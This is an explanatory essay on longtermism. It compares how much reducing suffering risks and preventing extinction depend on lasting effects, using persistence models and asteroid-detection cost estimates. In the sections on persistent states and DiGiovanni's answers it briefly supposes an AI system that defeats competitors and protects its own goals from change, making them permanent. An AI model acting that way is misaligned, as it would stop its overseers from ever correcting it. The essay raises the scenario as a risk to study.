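# Why reducing suffering risks depends more on lasting effects than preventing extinction does

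## The two arguments and what each assumes

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering that would be significant relative to all expected future suffering. People who work to reduce them, like people who work to prevent human extinction, believe that a modest effort now can greatly change the far future. But the two groups may need different assumptions to believe this. Suppose engineers deflect an asteroid that would have killed everyone. A few centuries later, their descendants speak other languages, live under other governments and disagree with the engineers about nearly everything, but they are alive because of the deflection. Suppose instead that a parliament outlaws some form of cruelty and a later parliament repeals the law. The law did some good while it stood, but after the repeal the cruelty resumes, and the world may soon look much as it would have if the law had never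 passed.

Cases like these can easily lead to the view that s-risk work depends more on lasting effects than extinction prevention does. The philosophers Greaves and Tarsney (2023) give a careful version of this contrast in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They think attempts to influence the far future generally look intractable. They make an exception for human extinction and other existential catastrophes (irreversible outcomes about as bad as extinction), because there is an obvious reason the world would stay in such a condition once it got there. They see no clear mechanism that would make improvements in moral values or political institutions last in the same way, and they add that people have been pulling values and institutions in competing directions for thousands of years. However, their exception is wider than the asteroid example suggests, because it covers any irreversible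 catastrophe, which would include some s-risks.

*Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which DiGiovanni wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on the subject, describes several forms an s-risk might take. Some would be side effects. A future economy might run on enormous numbers of digital minds that suffer as they work, even though no one wishes them harm. Others would be deliberate, as when a sadistic or vengeful ruler gains control of powerful technology. Suffering might also arise without any agent causing it, among wild animals on other planets. The nearest precedent DiGiovanni offers is factory farming, though an s-risk would be far larger. Meat producers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 onwards and about 70 billion a year by 2020, and factory farming plausibly accounts for a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history.

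Both causes rest on claims about leverage, meaning the expected long-run difference that an early actor makes per unit of effort. "Expected" here means averaged over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) take as their most cautious estimate a future of 10¹⁴ human lives, with ten billion lives a century for ten thousand centuries. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, then adds 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁴ lives in expectation, or a million. But this calculation only works if the effect of the effort reaches all those lives. A reform that lasts one century and leaves no trace afterwards reaches ten billion of them, which is still a lot of people but only one ten-thousandth of the astronomical total.

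### Washing out and persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill use the term "washing-out hypothesis" for the general worry that the difference in expected value between two actions may shrink as one looks further ahead, so fast that near-term effects determine which action is better. An action washes out when its expected effects fade with time, even though its actual effects may last. For example, a chance meeting today could alter who is born in every later generation, but nobody can tell in advance whether that change will be for better or worse, so it gives no one a reason to arrange or prevent the meeting. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the hypothesis is true of some decisions but deny that it is true of everything a society could do with its money. To support that denial, they need only find some exceptions.

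One way to find lasting effects is to start with the set of every exact condition the world could be in at a single moment. History is a path through this set. A persistent state is a region that the path, once inside, will on average take an extremely long time to leave. Suppose there are two such regions, one much better than the other, and the world is in neither but may soon settle into one. Anyone who can shift the odds towards the better region can then have an influence that doesn't fade quickly. They need a fairly good idea of which way the odds will shift and which region is better, but they don't need to forecast the next million years.

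Extinction is the leading example. If humans died out, the chance that they would evolve again is minuscule, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that survival is persistent too, since humanity can expect a very long future despite the dangers it faces. The example fits the recipe a little awkwardly because humanity already exists, so the choice is between staying in one persistent state and falling into another. Averting extinction keeps the world in the state it was already in, with people still exposed to later dangers.

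Other persistent states contain people, or at least minds. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who takes control of the world with the help of superintelligent AI, then passes that control to a successor system built around the same ideology. Software does not age and can copy itself indefinitely, so the regime might last as long as civilisation does. How good or bad that future would be depends largely on the system's goals.

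Entering such a condition is an example of lock-in, an event after which some feature of civilisation is very unlikely to leave a narrow range. The feature may be a constitution, a distribution of power or an attitude to animals, and everything else can keep changing. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, defines lock-in slightly more strictly, requiring that civilisation be extremely unlikely ever to leave the range. A regime with a constant one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year would last a million years on average and would surely count as persistent, but over a long enough future it would almost certainly fall. Much of the disagreement about lasting effects concerns durations like this, which are very long by human standards but short compared with the age of the stars.

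An intervention's target state is the condition it tries to bring about, and its complement state is the condition that holds if it fails. For the asteroid, the target state is human existence and the complement state is extinction. For the cruelty law, they are a world with the ban and a world without it. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, treats both kinds of project as attempts to make a persistent difference, which requires both the target state and the complement state to be durable. For the law, neither state is very durable, because a later parliament may repeal the ban, and if the first parliament had voted it down, another might have passed it anyway.

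Option value is the value of keeping a choice open for later people who may know more. Because of it, some people lean towards preventing extinction even when they are unsure what a good future would be. Extinction destroys all of humanity's options at once, whereas a repealed law can be passed again.

### The arguments as premises

The argument for preventing extinction, in the form that Greaves and MacAskill give it, comes to this:

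1. The future of humanity could hold a vast number of lives.
2. People alive now can lower the probability of extinction.
3. Extinction would be permanent.
4. If humanity avoids extinction now, it will probably go on existing for a very long time.
5. A future with humanity in it is good in expectation.
6. So people who lower the probability of extinction now have great leverage over the far future.

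Nothing on this list requires any particular value, law or institution to endure. Even if the descendants of the people the engineers saved abandon everything the engineers believed in, the conclusion still holds, provided those descendants survive and their prospects, averaged over all the ways things might go, are good. The conclusion depends heavily on that last condition. Greaves and MacAskill assume that people on average have lives of significantly positive welfare, and that adding such lives makes the world better. Someone who thinks that preventing intense suffering matters much more than creating happiness may deny that the prospects are good, and may even doubt that lowering the risk of extinction is an improvement.

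The argument for reducing s-risks needs a different list:

1. The future could hold a vast number of beings able to suffer, and in some possible futures they suffer on a scale that dwarfs anything in history.
2. Preventing severe suffering has high moral priority, and much of the suffering that people could prevent lies in those worst futures.
3. People alive now can make those futures less probable.
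4. Their influence lasts, because either (a) some specific content, such as a value, a legal rule or the design of an AI system, endures for as long as it has work to do, or (b) the suffering they avert would itself have been permanent.
5. So people who work on s-risks now have great leverage over the far future.

This argument expands a shorter one in Baumann (2020), *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, which has three premises: longtermism (the view that the far-future effects of present actions matter most), a priority on avoiding suffering, and a focus on worst cases. Baumann explains the worst-case focus by comparing three futures, one with no severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one with an astronomical amount. Baumann claims that the difference between today's level and the astronomical one is so much larger than the difference between today's level and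 zero that preventing the astronomical outcome deserves priority even if it is improbable. The three-premise version treats lasting influence as part of longtermism, where it is easy to overlook. Making it a separate premise shows that there are two quite different ways to satisfy it.

Under (a), the s-risk argument does seem to make a stronger assumption than the extinction argument, because it needs something narrower to last. Humanity can survive under nearly every religion, legal code and style of government that people have tried, so most of what later generations might do would not cause extinction. A ban on one form of cruelty is compatible with far fewer of their choices. It could end through repeal, a change in public feeling, or a new technology that its drafters did not foresee.

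Under (b), by contrast, if the alternative was a cruel regime that would never have ended, only the absence of that regime has to last, and many societies with very different values would meet that condition. The asteroid case has a similar structure, because extinction is permanent and the regime is assumed to be permanent too. In both cases, the people who averted the danger must hope that the same thing does not happen a little later in another way.

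Unlike the argument for preventing extinction, the s-risk argument does not assume that the future is good in expectation. It can hold whether one expects the future to be wonderful on average or dreadful. Since neither argument's premises are weaker in every respect, the claim that the s-risk argument "needs a stronger assumption" can only refer to how long effects last.

### Later decisions

Advocates of s-risk work know about the problem. Baumann, who favours giving s-risks moderate priority, concedes that later decisions can, and likely will, change most of what people can hope to affect now. The only exception would be some kind of lock-in, which Baumann sets aside. Also, if the future is very big, a vast number of autonomous people will shape it, so any one early actor will have proportionally less influence. Baumann says one can argue that this dilution exactly cancels the astronomical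 stakes unless the present generation is in an exceptional position.

The present generation may have more than an equal share of influence over the long-term future. Baumann points out that earlier people can influence later ones but not the reverse, so the present generation would be a bottleneck through which a much larger future civilisation has to pass. This doesn't show whether the effects of any given reform will last, and Baumann's practical advice is modest. He suggests aiming to improve the state of civilisation one or two centuries from now and hoping that this benefits the very long run.

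DiGiovanni faces the same objection and gives two answers. One is to steer away from persistent states that are prone to s-risks. If the world may soon enter a persistent state, and an intervention can foreseeably make a safer one more likely, the people intervening need to understand only the fairly near-term effects that influence which state it enters. DiGiovanni thinks the arrival of very capable AI could lead to such a state, because a system that defeated its competitors and protected its own goals from change might make those goals permanent. DiGiovanni admits that it may be very hard to tell which persistent states are dangerous, or to stop a gradual drift towards them.

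The other answer is to equip later people to act. They will know more about the dangers than anyone does today, although they may have less time to prepare. DiGiovanni suggests that present work could leave them detailed research on what makes s-risks more likely, habits of cooperation between people with different aims, and norms against actions that risk immense suffering. This avoids having to choose the right safeguard centuries in advance. But later people must still read the research, the norms must last until they are needed, and the people who inherit them must want to use them well. Greaves and MacAskill raise the same problem for a public fund that saves money for a later opportunity to help the far future, because each year there is some risk that a government will spend it badly. Still, requiring a norm to last until a decisive moment is much less demanding than requiring it to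 last forever.

Both answers fit a general test that DiGiovanni takes from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. An intervention should be contingent, meaning that its outcome depends on what people do in the near term, and persistent, meaning that the result does not easily turn into something else. Preventing extinction can fail the test of contingency if the danger was never real or someone else would have dealt with it. Its reputation comes from how persistent its result is. DiGiovanni (2025) raises a more radical doubt in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, arguing that people are unaware of so many relevant futures that they cannot compare the overall expected value of any strategies. If that is right, it counts against deflecting asteroids for the sake of the far future as much as against reforming laws.

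Some people hold a strong form of the contrast, in which preventing extinction changes the far future no matter what comes later and almost nothing else does. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the second claim "persistence skepticism" and rejects it on the ground that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. A sceptic can simply disagree with that judgement of the probabilities. The first claim is also open to doubt. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, starts from a strong intuition that the effects of most actions wash out and that extinction is the clear exception. She then notices that the effects of rescuing humanity this decade would also wash out if humanity died out a few decades later. Ben Millwood replies that without a permanent fall in the risk, one is "just delaying extinction rather than preventing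 it", and that whatever causes such a fall, such as settling space, might make ideas and social structures durable too. The strong form therefore needs testing against particular proposals, and whether survival would last is as open to question as whether laws and values would.

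## How to calculate how long an early success matters

Laws, values and human survival can each last a long or a short time, so comparing them requires a calculation. In Tarsney's framework, the expected value of a project that tries to move the world into a better state and keep it there depends on four factors. Importance is how much better it is, on average, for the world to be in the target state at a given time than in the complement state, meaning outside the target state. Tractability is how much the project can raise the probability of reaching the target state. Persistence is how long the target state will last, on average, once reached. Complement persistence is how long the complement state would have lasted without the project.

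Complement persistence is easy to overlook. If a ban on some form of cruelty stands for 500 years, but the next parliament would have passed it five years later anyway, the reformers only brought the ban forward by five years.

Tarsney concentrates on the two kinds of persistence because he thinks sceptics have their best case there. Doubts about whether well-meaning people can change the world much apply equally to near-term charity and long-term projects, but doubts about persistence count specifically against the long-term ones. Doubts about persistence can also shrink an estimate by many orders of magnitude, roughly enough to bring astronomical numbers down to the level of near-term benefits.

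He calls whatever ends the difference an "exogenous nullifying event", exogenous because its probability does not depend on whether the project went ahead. A negative event puts the world into the complement state. For a project to prevent extinction, that would be a later catastrophe, such as a self-destructive war or a lethal pathogen. A positive event puts the world into the target state, as when another intelligent species evolves on Earth after humans have died out. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether the project succeeded. If engineers deflect an asteroid in 2100 and a pathogen kills everyone in 9000, the engineers gave humanity 6,900 more years, but in 9001 humans are extinct, as they would have been without the deflection.

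### Two models of a grant

Tarsney applies the framework to a grant of $1 million. Spending the money on public health in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, a figure he extrapolates from estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The money could instead pay for work on existential risks, such as research on new pathogens. He counts only the benefits of this research that arrive more than a thousand years from now, and he mostly chooses inputs unfavourable to it.

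His estimate of tractability is especially cautious. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the hours that humanity will work in that time. On his estimate, that would raise the chance of survival by two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

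In the steady state model, humanity never leaves the Solar System and keeps producing as much value each year as it does today, which he puts at six billion years of healthy life, for at most 500 million years. In the cubic growth model, people begin to settle other stars a thousand years from now and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people per star. The volume of space they occupy grows as the cube of time.

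Both models use a single constant yearly rate, r, for both kinds of nullifying event. Tarsney regards r as the most consequential input to the cubic growth model and the hardest to estimate, so he works out how low it must be for the research to do more good than the public health programme, rather than picking a value. He also recalculates the steady state model with less cautious inputs, where the grant cuts the risk of catastrophe by one in ten billion and the future civilisation produces a hundred times as much value as today's. The table converts each break-even rate into an average waiting time, 1/r.

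| Model | Break-even rate per year | Average wait for a nullifying event |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic growth | 0.000135 | about 7,400 years |
| Steady state | 0.000000012 | about 83 million years |
| Steady state, less cautious inputs | 0.006 | about 170 years |

He thinks the true rate could well be below 0.000135, though this is far from obvious. The threshold of 0.000000012 looks very hard for a civilisation confined to one star system to meet. But the less cautious inputs raise the threshold by a factor of 500,000, so a verdict on the grant depends on tractability and importance as well as persistence. It also depends on how we handle uncertainty about r, because even a small probability of a very low rate adds a lot to the average.

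Persistence matters much more if the civilisation is growing. In the cubic growth model, lowering r from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 multiplies the value of the grant by 10,000, because success lasts ten times as long and the civilisation fills about a thousand times as much space by the end of that time.

Tarsney explains in a note that he chose extinction as the worked example mainly because it is easy to quantify. The model could also describe attempts to improve political institutions or moral values. He suspects that r is significantly higher for those attempts, since people can undo a reform fairly easily, and if it fails now, others may achieve it later. He gives no number for this intuitive judgement, but it expresses the contrast between survival and values as a difference in r.

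### The simplest version

The rate r is the sum of a failure rate and a recovery rate. The failure rate, a, is the yearly chance that the target state ends once the world has reached it. The recovery rate, b, is the yearly chance that the complement state would have turned into the target state anyway.

Imagine two copies of the world, one where a project has just succeeded and one where it has just failed. The probability of being in the target state is 1 in the successful copy and 0 in the other, so the difference between them is 1. A year later, the successful copy is still in the target state with probability 1 − a, and the other copy has reached it with probability b. The difference has shrunk to 1 − a − b. Every further year multiplies it by 1 − a − b again. When the rates are small, the difference after t years is very close to

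e^(−(a+b)t)

where e is the constant 2.718... Adding up the difference over all future years gives its expected duration, 1/(a+b). The value of the project is then

(change in probability) × (value difference per year) / (a + b)

The change in probability is tractability, the value difference per year is importance, and the two rates account for persistence and complement persistence. Apart from the cut-off at 500 million years, this is the steady state model.

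The rates in the next table are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate.

| Early success | Failure rate a | Recovery rate b | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction averted | 1/10,000 | 1/100 million | about 10,000 years |
| Protective norm adopted | 1/200 | 1/300 | 120 years |
| Permanent suffering state averted | 1/10,000 | 0 | 10,000 years |

When people avert extinction, the recovery rate is so low that it shortens the duration by only one year, though the true rate depends on the chance that another civilisation would replace humanity. Extinction may be close to permanent, but on these numbers the duration is still limited to 10,000 years, almost entirely by the chance of a later catastrophe.

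The protective norm, such as a rule against some form of cruelty, would survive for 200 years on average. Without the campaign, it would have appeared after 300 years on average. The difference the campaign makes lasts only 120 years on average, because it ends either when the norm is lost or when the norm would have appeared anyway. After a thousand years, about 90% of the difference from averting extinction remains, compared with about 0.02% of the difference from the norm. A 120-year difference could still be enough if the norm only has to hold through a short period of danger.

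Making the norm impossible to repeal would reduce a to zero but raise the duration only to 300 years, because by then other people would probably have introduced the norm anyway. To make a difference for a very long time, the campaigners need a norm that will last and that nobody else would have established.

The value of an effort also depends on the value difference success makes each year and on how far the effort shifts the probability of success. If the value difference per year were the same, a campaign for the norm would have to shift that probability about 83 times as far as an asteroid programme to be worth as much. Some campaigns may be able to do that, because a single vote can decide whether a law passes.

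For the permanent suffering state, b is zero by assumption, because the suffering would never have ended by itself. The failure rate, a, is the yearly chance that civilisation later falls into another such state. If a is the same as in the extinction case, the duration is practically the same too. The values and laws of the society that escaped affect the calculation only by changing a.

### When the disaster never comes back

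If the failure rate stays constant over a long enough future, averting a disaster once only delays it, as Millwood said of extinction. But civilisation might reach a state in which the disaster can no longer happen.

Suppose civilisation has just escaped a permanent suffering state. Each year there is a chance s that it falls into another one, and a chance c that it reaches a permanent ending without such suffering. Here c covers every ending of that sort, from a stable civilisation with reliable protections to the extinction of all beings that can suffer. If neither happens, the future stays open for another year. In whichever year one of them does happen, the odds are c to s in favour of the suffering-free ending. The averted disaster therefore never recurs with probability

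c / (s + c)

If s is 0.2% a year and c is 0.8% a year, again for illustration, the probability is 80%. This result depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both were a hundred times lower, the probability would still be 80%, but the average wait for one ending or the other would be 10,000 years instead of 100.

The possibility of a safe ending greatly increases how long the success matters. With s at 0.2% and no chance of a safe ending, the expected duration is 500 years. If c is instead 0.8%, the difference falls from 1 to 0.8 and then stays there, so in a future of 100 million years the expected duration is about 80 million years.

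The same formula applies to survival. Let s be the yearly chance of a later extinction, and c the yearly chance that humanity becomes permanently safe from extinction. The same numbers give 80%. However, different events count toward c. Extinction counts as a safe ending for someone trying to prevent suffering, whereas a cruel regime that could never collapse might count as permanent safety from extinction. The value of c could therefore be quite different for the two causes, even in the same world.

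Both formulas are the same whether the danger is extinction or suffering, so any difference in how much the two causes rely on lasting effects must come from the rates. A norm will fade quickly if a and b are both high, but would last as well as survival does if both are low.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives reasons to think that some institutions could have very low failure rates. Past rulers died and had only loose control over the next generation's values, but future rulers might live indefinitely or design successors who share their views. Technological change has also unseated many regimes, and it would slow down as fewer discoveries remained. The essay concludes that other events this century could have effects about as persistent as those of extinction. Its mechanisms rely on technologies that do not yet exist, so we can't use them to estimate *a*, but they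 make it risky to assume that future institutions will fail as often as past ones.

### Changing rates and changing values

Both formulas assume that the rates are constant. Tarsney assumes this too, partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring long-term projects. Thornley points out in *Summary*, an outline of the paper, that the constant rate applies only after the first thousand years. The assumption is therefore compatible with the view that humanity is now passing through an unusually dangerous period, which Tarsney finds plausible but speculative. Hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined the risks that most worry people today, and further technology may bring new ones.

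The risk could even rise steadily. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth under transformative AI, includes a case in which the yearly risk of extinction is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so the risk rises by the same amount each year as consumption grows exponentially. Even a slow increase can shorten the expected duration considerably. If the failure rate began at one in 10,000 a year and rose by another one in 10,000 every century, averting extinction would make a difference for about 1,160 years on average, instead of 10,000 with a constant rate. In another version of the model, the risk levels off at a ceiling, which would matter more than the starting rate over a long future.

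The failure rate of institutions and norms may fall with age. If the rate were constant, an old norm would have the same expected remaining life as a new one. Under Lindy's law, a rule of thumb about things that do not physically wear out, expected remaining life grows in proportion to age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the rule to detectable signs of alien technology, shows that lifetimes then follow a power law, in which very long survival is much more common than under a constant rate. If expected remaining life equalled age, a 10-year-old norm would be expected to last another 10 years, and a 200-year-old norm another 200. A reform would be most likely to fail when it was new, so an average taken from old and famous laws would understate that risk.

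Deliberate entrenchment could have a similar effect. Forethought describes a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. If, for example, they had a 90% chance of getting through each stage, they would have a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which take 10,230 years. With a constant 10% chance of losing power every decade, their chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. So a forecast that assumes the first decade's risk stays constant could badly underestimate how long a regime would last.

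The two-state model does not fit every change. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values are equally likely to improve or worsen by one step in each period. A reform that improves them by one step raises their expected level by one step at every later time, even though no particular state persists. This expected effect would fade only if something pulled the society back towards its old values, or led it to the same values with or without the reform.

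The duration formula also assumes that each year of success is worth the same. If each year's value instead grew as the cube of the time since success, the 83-fold difference in duration between averting extinction and adopting the norm would become a difference in value of about 48 million-fold. Growth in yearly value therefore magnifies any difference in the rates.

The value difference might also change sign. Tarsney considers whether a large civilisation might survive but drift between good and bad conditions, so that the expected value of its survival is close to zero. He doubts this, because the good and bad possibilities would have to balance almost exactly, but he thinks it deserves investigation. This is less of a concern for averting a permanent suffering state, because that state would be terrible in every year it lasted, and an alternative could vary widely in quality and still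 be much better.

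## Asteroid detection: survival also has to last

In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids and other objects that might collide with Earth. By 2012 the survey had cost $71 million, and astronomers had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across. They had also searched over 99% of the sky for asteroids at least 10 km across, large enough that an impact might kill everyone. Greaves and MacAskill treat the survey as a relatively robust example of spending that improves the far future.

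Their estimate multiplies three probabilities. An asteroid of 10 km or more hits Earth in roughly one century out of 1.5 million, a figure given by Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* They assume a 1% chance that such an impact would cause extinction. They also assume that early warning would cut this risk by a twentieth, because people could try to deflect the asteroid or prepare bunkers and food stocks. The survey therefore lowered the risk of extinction by about

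1/1,500,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

which comes to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100 spent. The last step is to multiply by the number of lives that the future can be expected to hold, for which they offer three estimates.

| Estimate | Expected future lives | Basis | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | Their minimum for a reasonable estimate, allowing for space settlement and digital minds | 500 million |
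| Low | 10¹⁸ | Equivalent to a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Solar System | 500 |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | Ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years | 0.05 |

Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Even on the restricted estimate, the survey saves twice as many, but that margin is fragile. Newberry puts the total cost of detection, including later spending, at about $600 million, which would reduce the survey's figure from 0.05 lives per $100 to about 0.006. The one-twentieth is also a placeholder, since nobody has ever averted an impact. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that finding the remaining large asteroids would save only 0.00003 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, but 0.3 on the low estimate, which is still far more than bednets save.

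The number of future lives in this calculation depends on how long humanity lasts. The restricted estimate assumes a million years, the typical lifespan of a mammal species. Greaves and MacAskill also cite research on natural risks alone, which suggests that humanity has at least 87,000 years left on average. With 87,000 years, the survey would have saved about 0.004 lives per $100, a sixth of what bednets achieve. To match bednets, the people it saved and their descendants would have to last 500,000 years on average. If the risk of extinction were constant, it would have to be no more than one in 5,000 per century.

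The low estimate depends on survival too. It is based on a Solar System civilisation that lasts ten billion years. If that civilisation had a 1% chance of dying out each century, it would last 10,000 years on average, and the benefit would fall from 500 lives per $100 to 0.0005.

However, asteroid detection has benefits that don't depend on a long future. Asteroids between 1 and 10 km across hit Earth about once in 5,000 centuries, and NASA estimated in 1992 that one could kill a quarter of the world's population. With Newberry's one-in-twenty chance of averting the harm, detection saves an expected 19,000 lives within a century. At the 2012 cost, that is about $3,700 per life, roughly as good as bednets. Only the claim that the survey was far better than bednets depends on a long future.

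### What other dangers do to the estimate

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think humanity is in great danger should expect less from preventing any one catastrophe. He starts with a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

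Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, counting this century as well as the later ones. Multiplying the two gives

fr × v/r = fv

so the level of risk cancels out. When the danger is greater, there is more risk to remove, but survivors can also expect a shorter future. Even eliminating all of this century's risk would be worth just one extra century.

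Asteroid detection does worse than this when other risks are high. It removes the same tiny amount of risk however likely a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic may be, so its value is that amount times v/r. Other dangers reduce this value because they shorten the expected future without giving astronomers any more risk to remove. If the total risk is 20% per century, the Spaceguard Survey saved 0.000025 lives per $100, a thousandth of the figure for bednets. That risk is close to Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100.

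Growth in the value of each century makes cutting extinction risk more valuable, and far more so when the risk is low. Thorstad finds that if value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20%, and almost 50,000 when it is 0.2%.

The same reasoning changes a well-known estimate of the cost of preventing pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used several methods to estimate the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. One method gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) adds a 20% risk per century from all causes and counts only the reduction in risk this century, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and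 $100,000. If the total risk is 1% per century instead, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000, still well above the roughly $100 for the best work in global health.

Thorstad is more generous to asteroid detection in *The scope of longtermism*. He accepts for the sake of argument that the survey's long-term benefits exceeded anything other programmes could achieve in the short term. But he warns that other existential risks might substantially reduce the number of future lives at stake.

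### A dangerous period that ends

The extinction argument can hold despite this objection if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan imagined that many civilisations discover how to destroy themselves, and that those that learn restraint in time reach safety.

The next table compares the Spaceguard Survey under several patterns of risk. It uses the 2012 cost and ten billion lives a century. Average survival is how long humanity lasts on average, counted from the start of this century, if it survives the century.

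| Risk of extinction per century | Average survival | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 500 years | 0.000025 |
| 1% forever | 10,000 years | 0.0005 |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.01% | about 135,000 years | 0.007 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | about 800,000 years | 0.04 |
| 0.01% forever | 1 million years | 0.05 |

A short dangerous period only slightly weakens the case for the survey if the later risk is low enough, but a long one weakens it a lot because humanity will probably go extinct from another cause before reaching safety. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. The first person should try hard to stay alive for the good years ahead. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever they do, so they might do better to enjoy the time they have.

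Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall quickly enough or far enough. If new technology is what makes this century dangerous, more powerful technology could make later centuries worse. Humanity might become wiser, but he finds no detailed account of how this would reduce risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry people most come from technology. The model's main result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but countries have an incentive to leave that expense to one another. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century. Thorstad thinks a few nearby colonies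 would offer little protection from a hostile AI or an engineered disease.

He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. This omission is significant because such an authority might preserve its laws and values for as long as it kept humanity alive. People who expect humanity to become safe in this way can't also assume that the effects of everything except survival will fade.

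*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questions whether the continuing risk is so high. The Stern Review on the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. A 0.1% annual risk implies an average survival of 1,000 years, and a 0.01% risk implies 10,000. Giving the two rates equal weight produces an average of 5,500 years. Even 10,000 years is far short of the 500,000 that the survey needs to match bednets.

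A stronger point in the same reply comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Even a 1% chance of lasting that long, with ten billion lives a century, would bring the survey's benefit to about 0.5 lives per $100, twenty times that of bednets. So the argument only requires that the chance of very long survival not be tiny, though Thorstad's criticisms are reasons to doubt even that.

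### How long the protection lasts

A project's effect on risk can also end while humanity survives. Muñoz Morán studies this in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, by extending the simple model from centuries to years. In the report, "persistence" means the number of years that a project reduces extinction risk, not how long humanity survives afterwards. A law limiting the computing power used for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, whereas a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

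In one example, the risk of extinction is about 0.22% a year for a century (20% in total) and 0.01% a year after that. A project halves the risk for five years, which raises the chance of getting through those years by about 0.56 percentage points. The future is worth a little over 5,100 years like the present one, so the project is worth about 28.6 such years. Most of this value comes long after the protection has ended.

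Muñoz Morán then tests twenty combinations of risk and growth for a much smaller project, which removes one ten-thousandth of the risk while it lasts. The table shows three of the results, in years of present-day value.

| Scenario | Protection lasts 1 year | 50 years | 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, constant value | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Time of perils, constant value | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
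| Time of perils, value grows as the cube of time | 10,900 | 546,000 | 2 million |

Extending the protection from one year to fifty makes the project about fifty times as valuable in every row, but extending it from fifty years to 2,000 multiplies the value by less than ten. The later years of protection are worth less because humanity may not survive until then, or because the dangerous period is already over. A second dangerous period lowers the value of short-lived protection by about a fifth but raises the value of protection that lasts 2,000 years, apparently because it covers both periods.

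Muñoz Morán suggests that protection will rarely last more than 50 years, since political and technological changes weaken it and other people may eventually take similar action anyway. If the level of risk and the value of each year stay constant, 50 years of protection from this small project are worth less than two days of the present world. The project is worth much more only if protection lasts longer, or if the future is much safer or grows rapidly. Under cubic growth with a time of perils, even one year of protection is worth thousands of years.

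Lasting protection has limited value if the remaining risk is high. Thorstad calculates that cutting a 20% risk by 90% in every future century would be worth only 45 times as much as the present century, because a 2% risk per century would remain. By contrast, an asteroid catalogue that is accurate for just one century could have enormous value if it helps humanity reach a very safe future, even if the catalogue is useless after that.

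### Whether anyone would replace humanity

If humans went extinct, another civilisation might eventually replace ours. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that if most other mammals survived, there would be a more than 50% chance of another species developing advanced technology in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth became uninhabitable. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

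If both probabilities are 50%, the chance that no one replaces humanity is 25%. Someone who expects other civilisations to be as good as a human one should then value preventing extinction about 75% less than if no replacement were possible. More generally, if a replacement would be worth q times as much as human civilisation, the value of preventing extinction is multiplied by

1 − 0.75q

If a replacement would be half as good as humanity, preventing extinction keeps 62.5% of its value. If the replacement would be more than a third better than humanity, preventing extinction has negative value on this calculation. People who want to prevent extinction therefore need some view about how humanity compares with its possible successors, even if it is only that they would be about as good as us.

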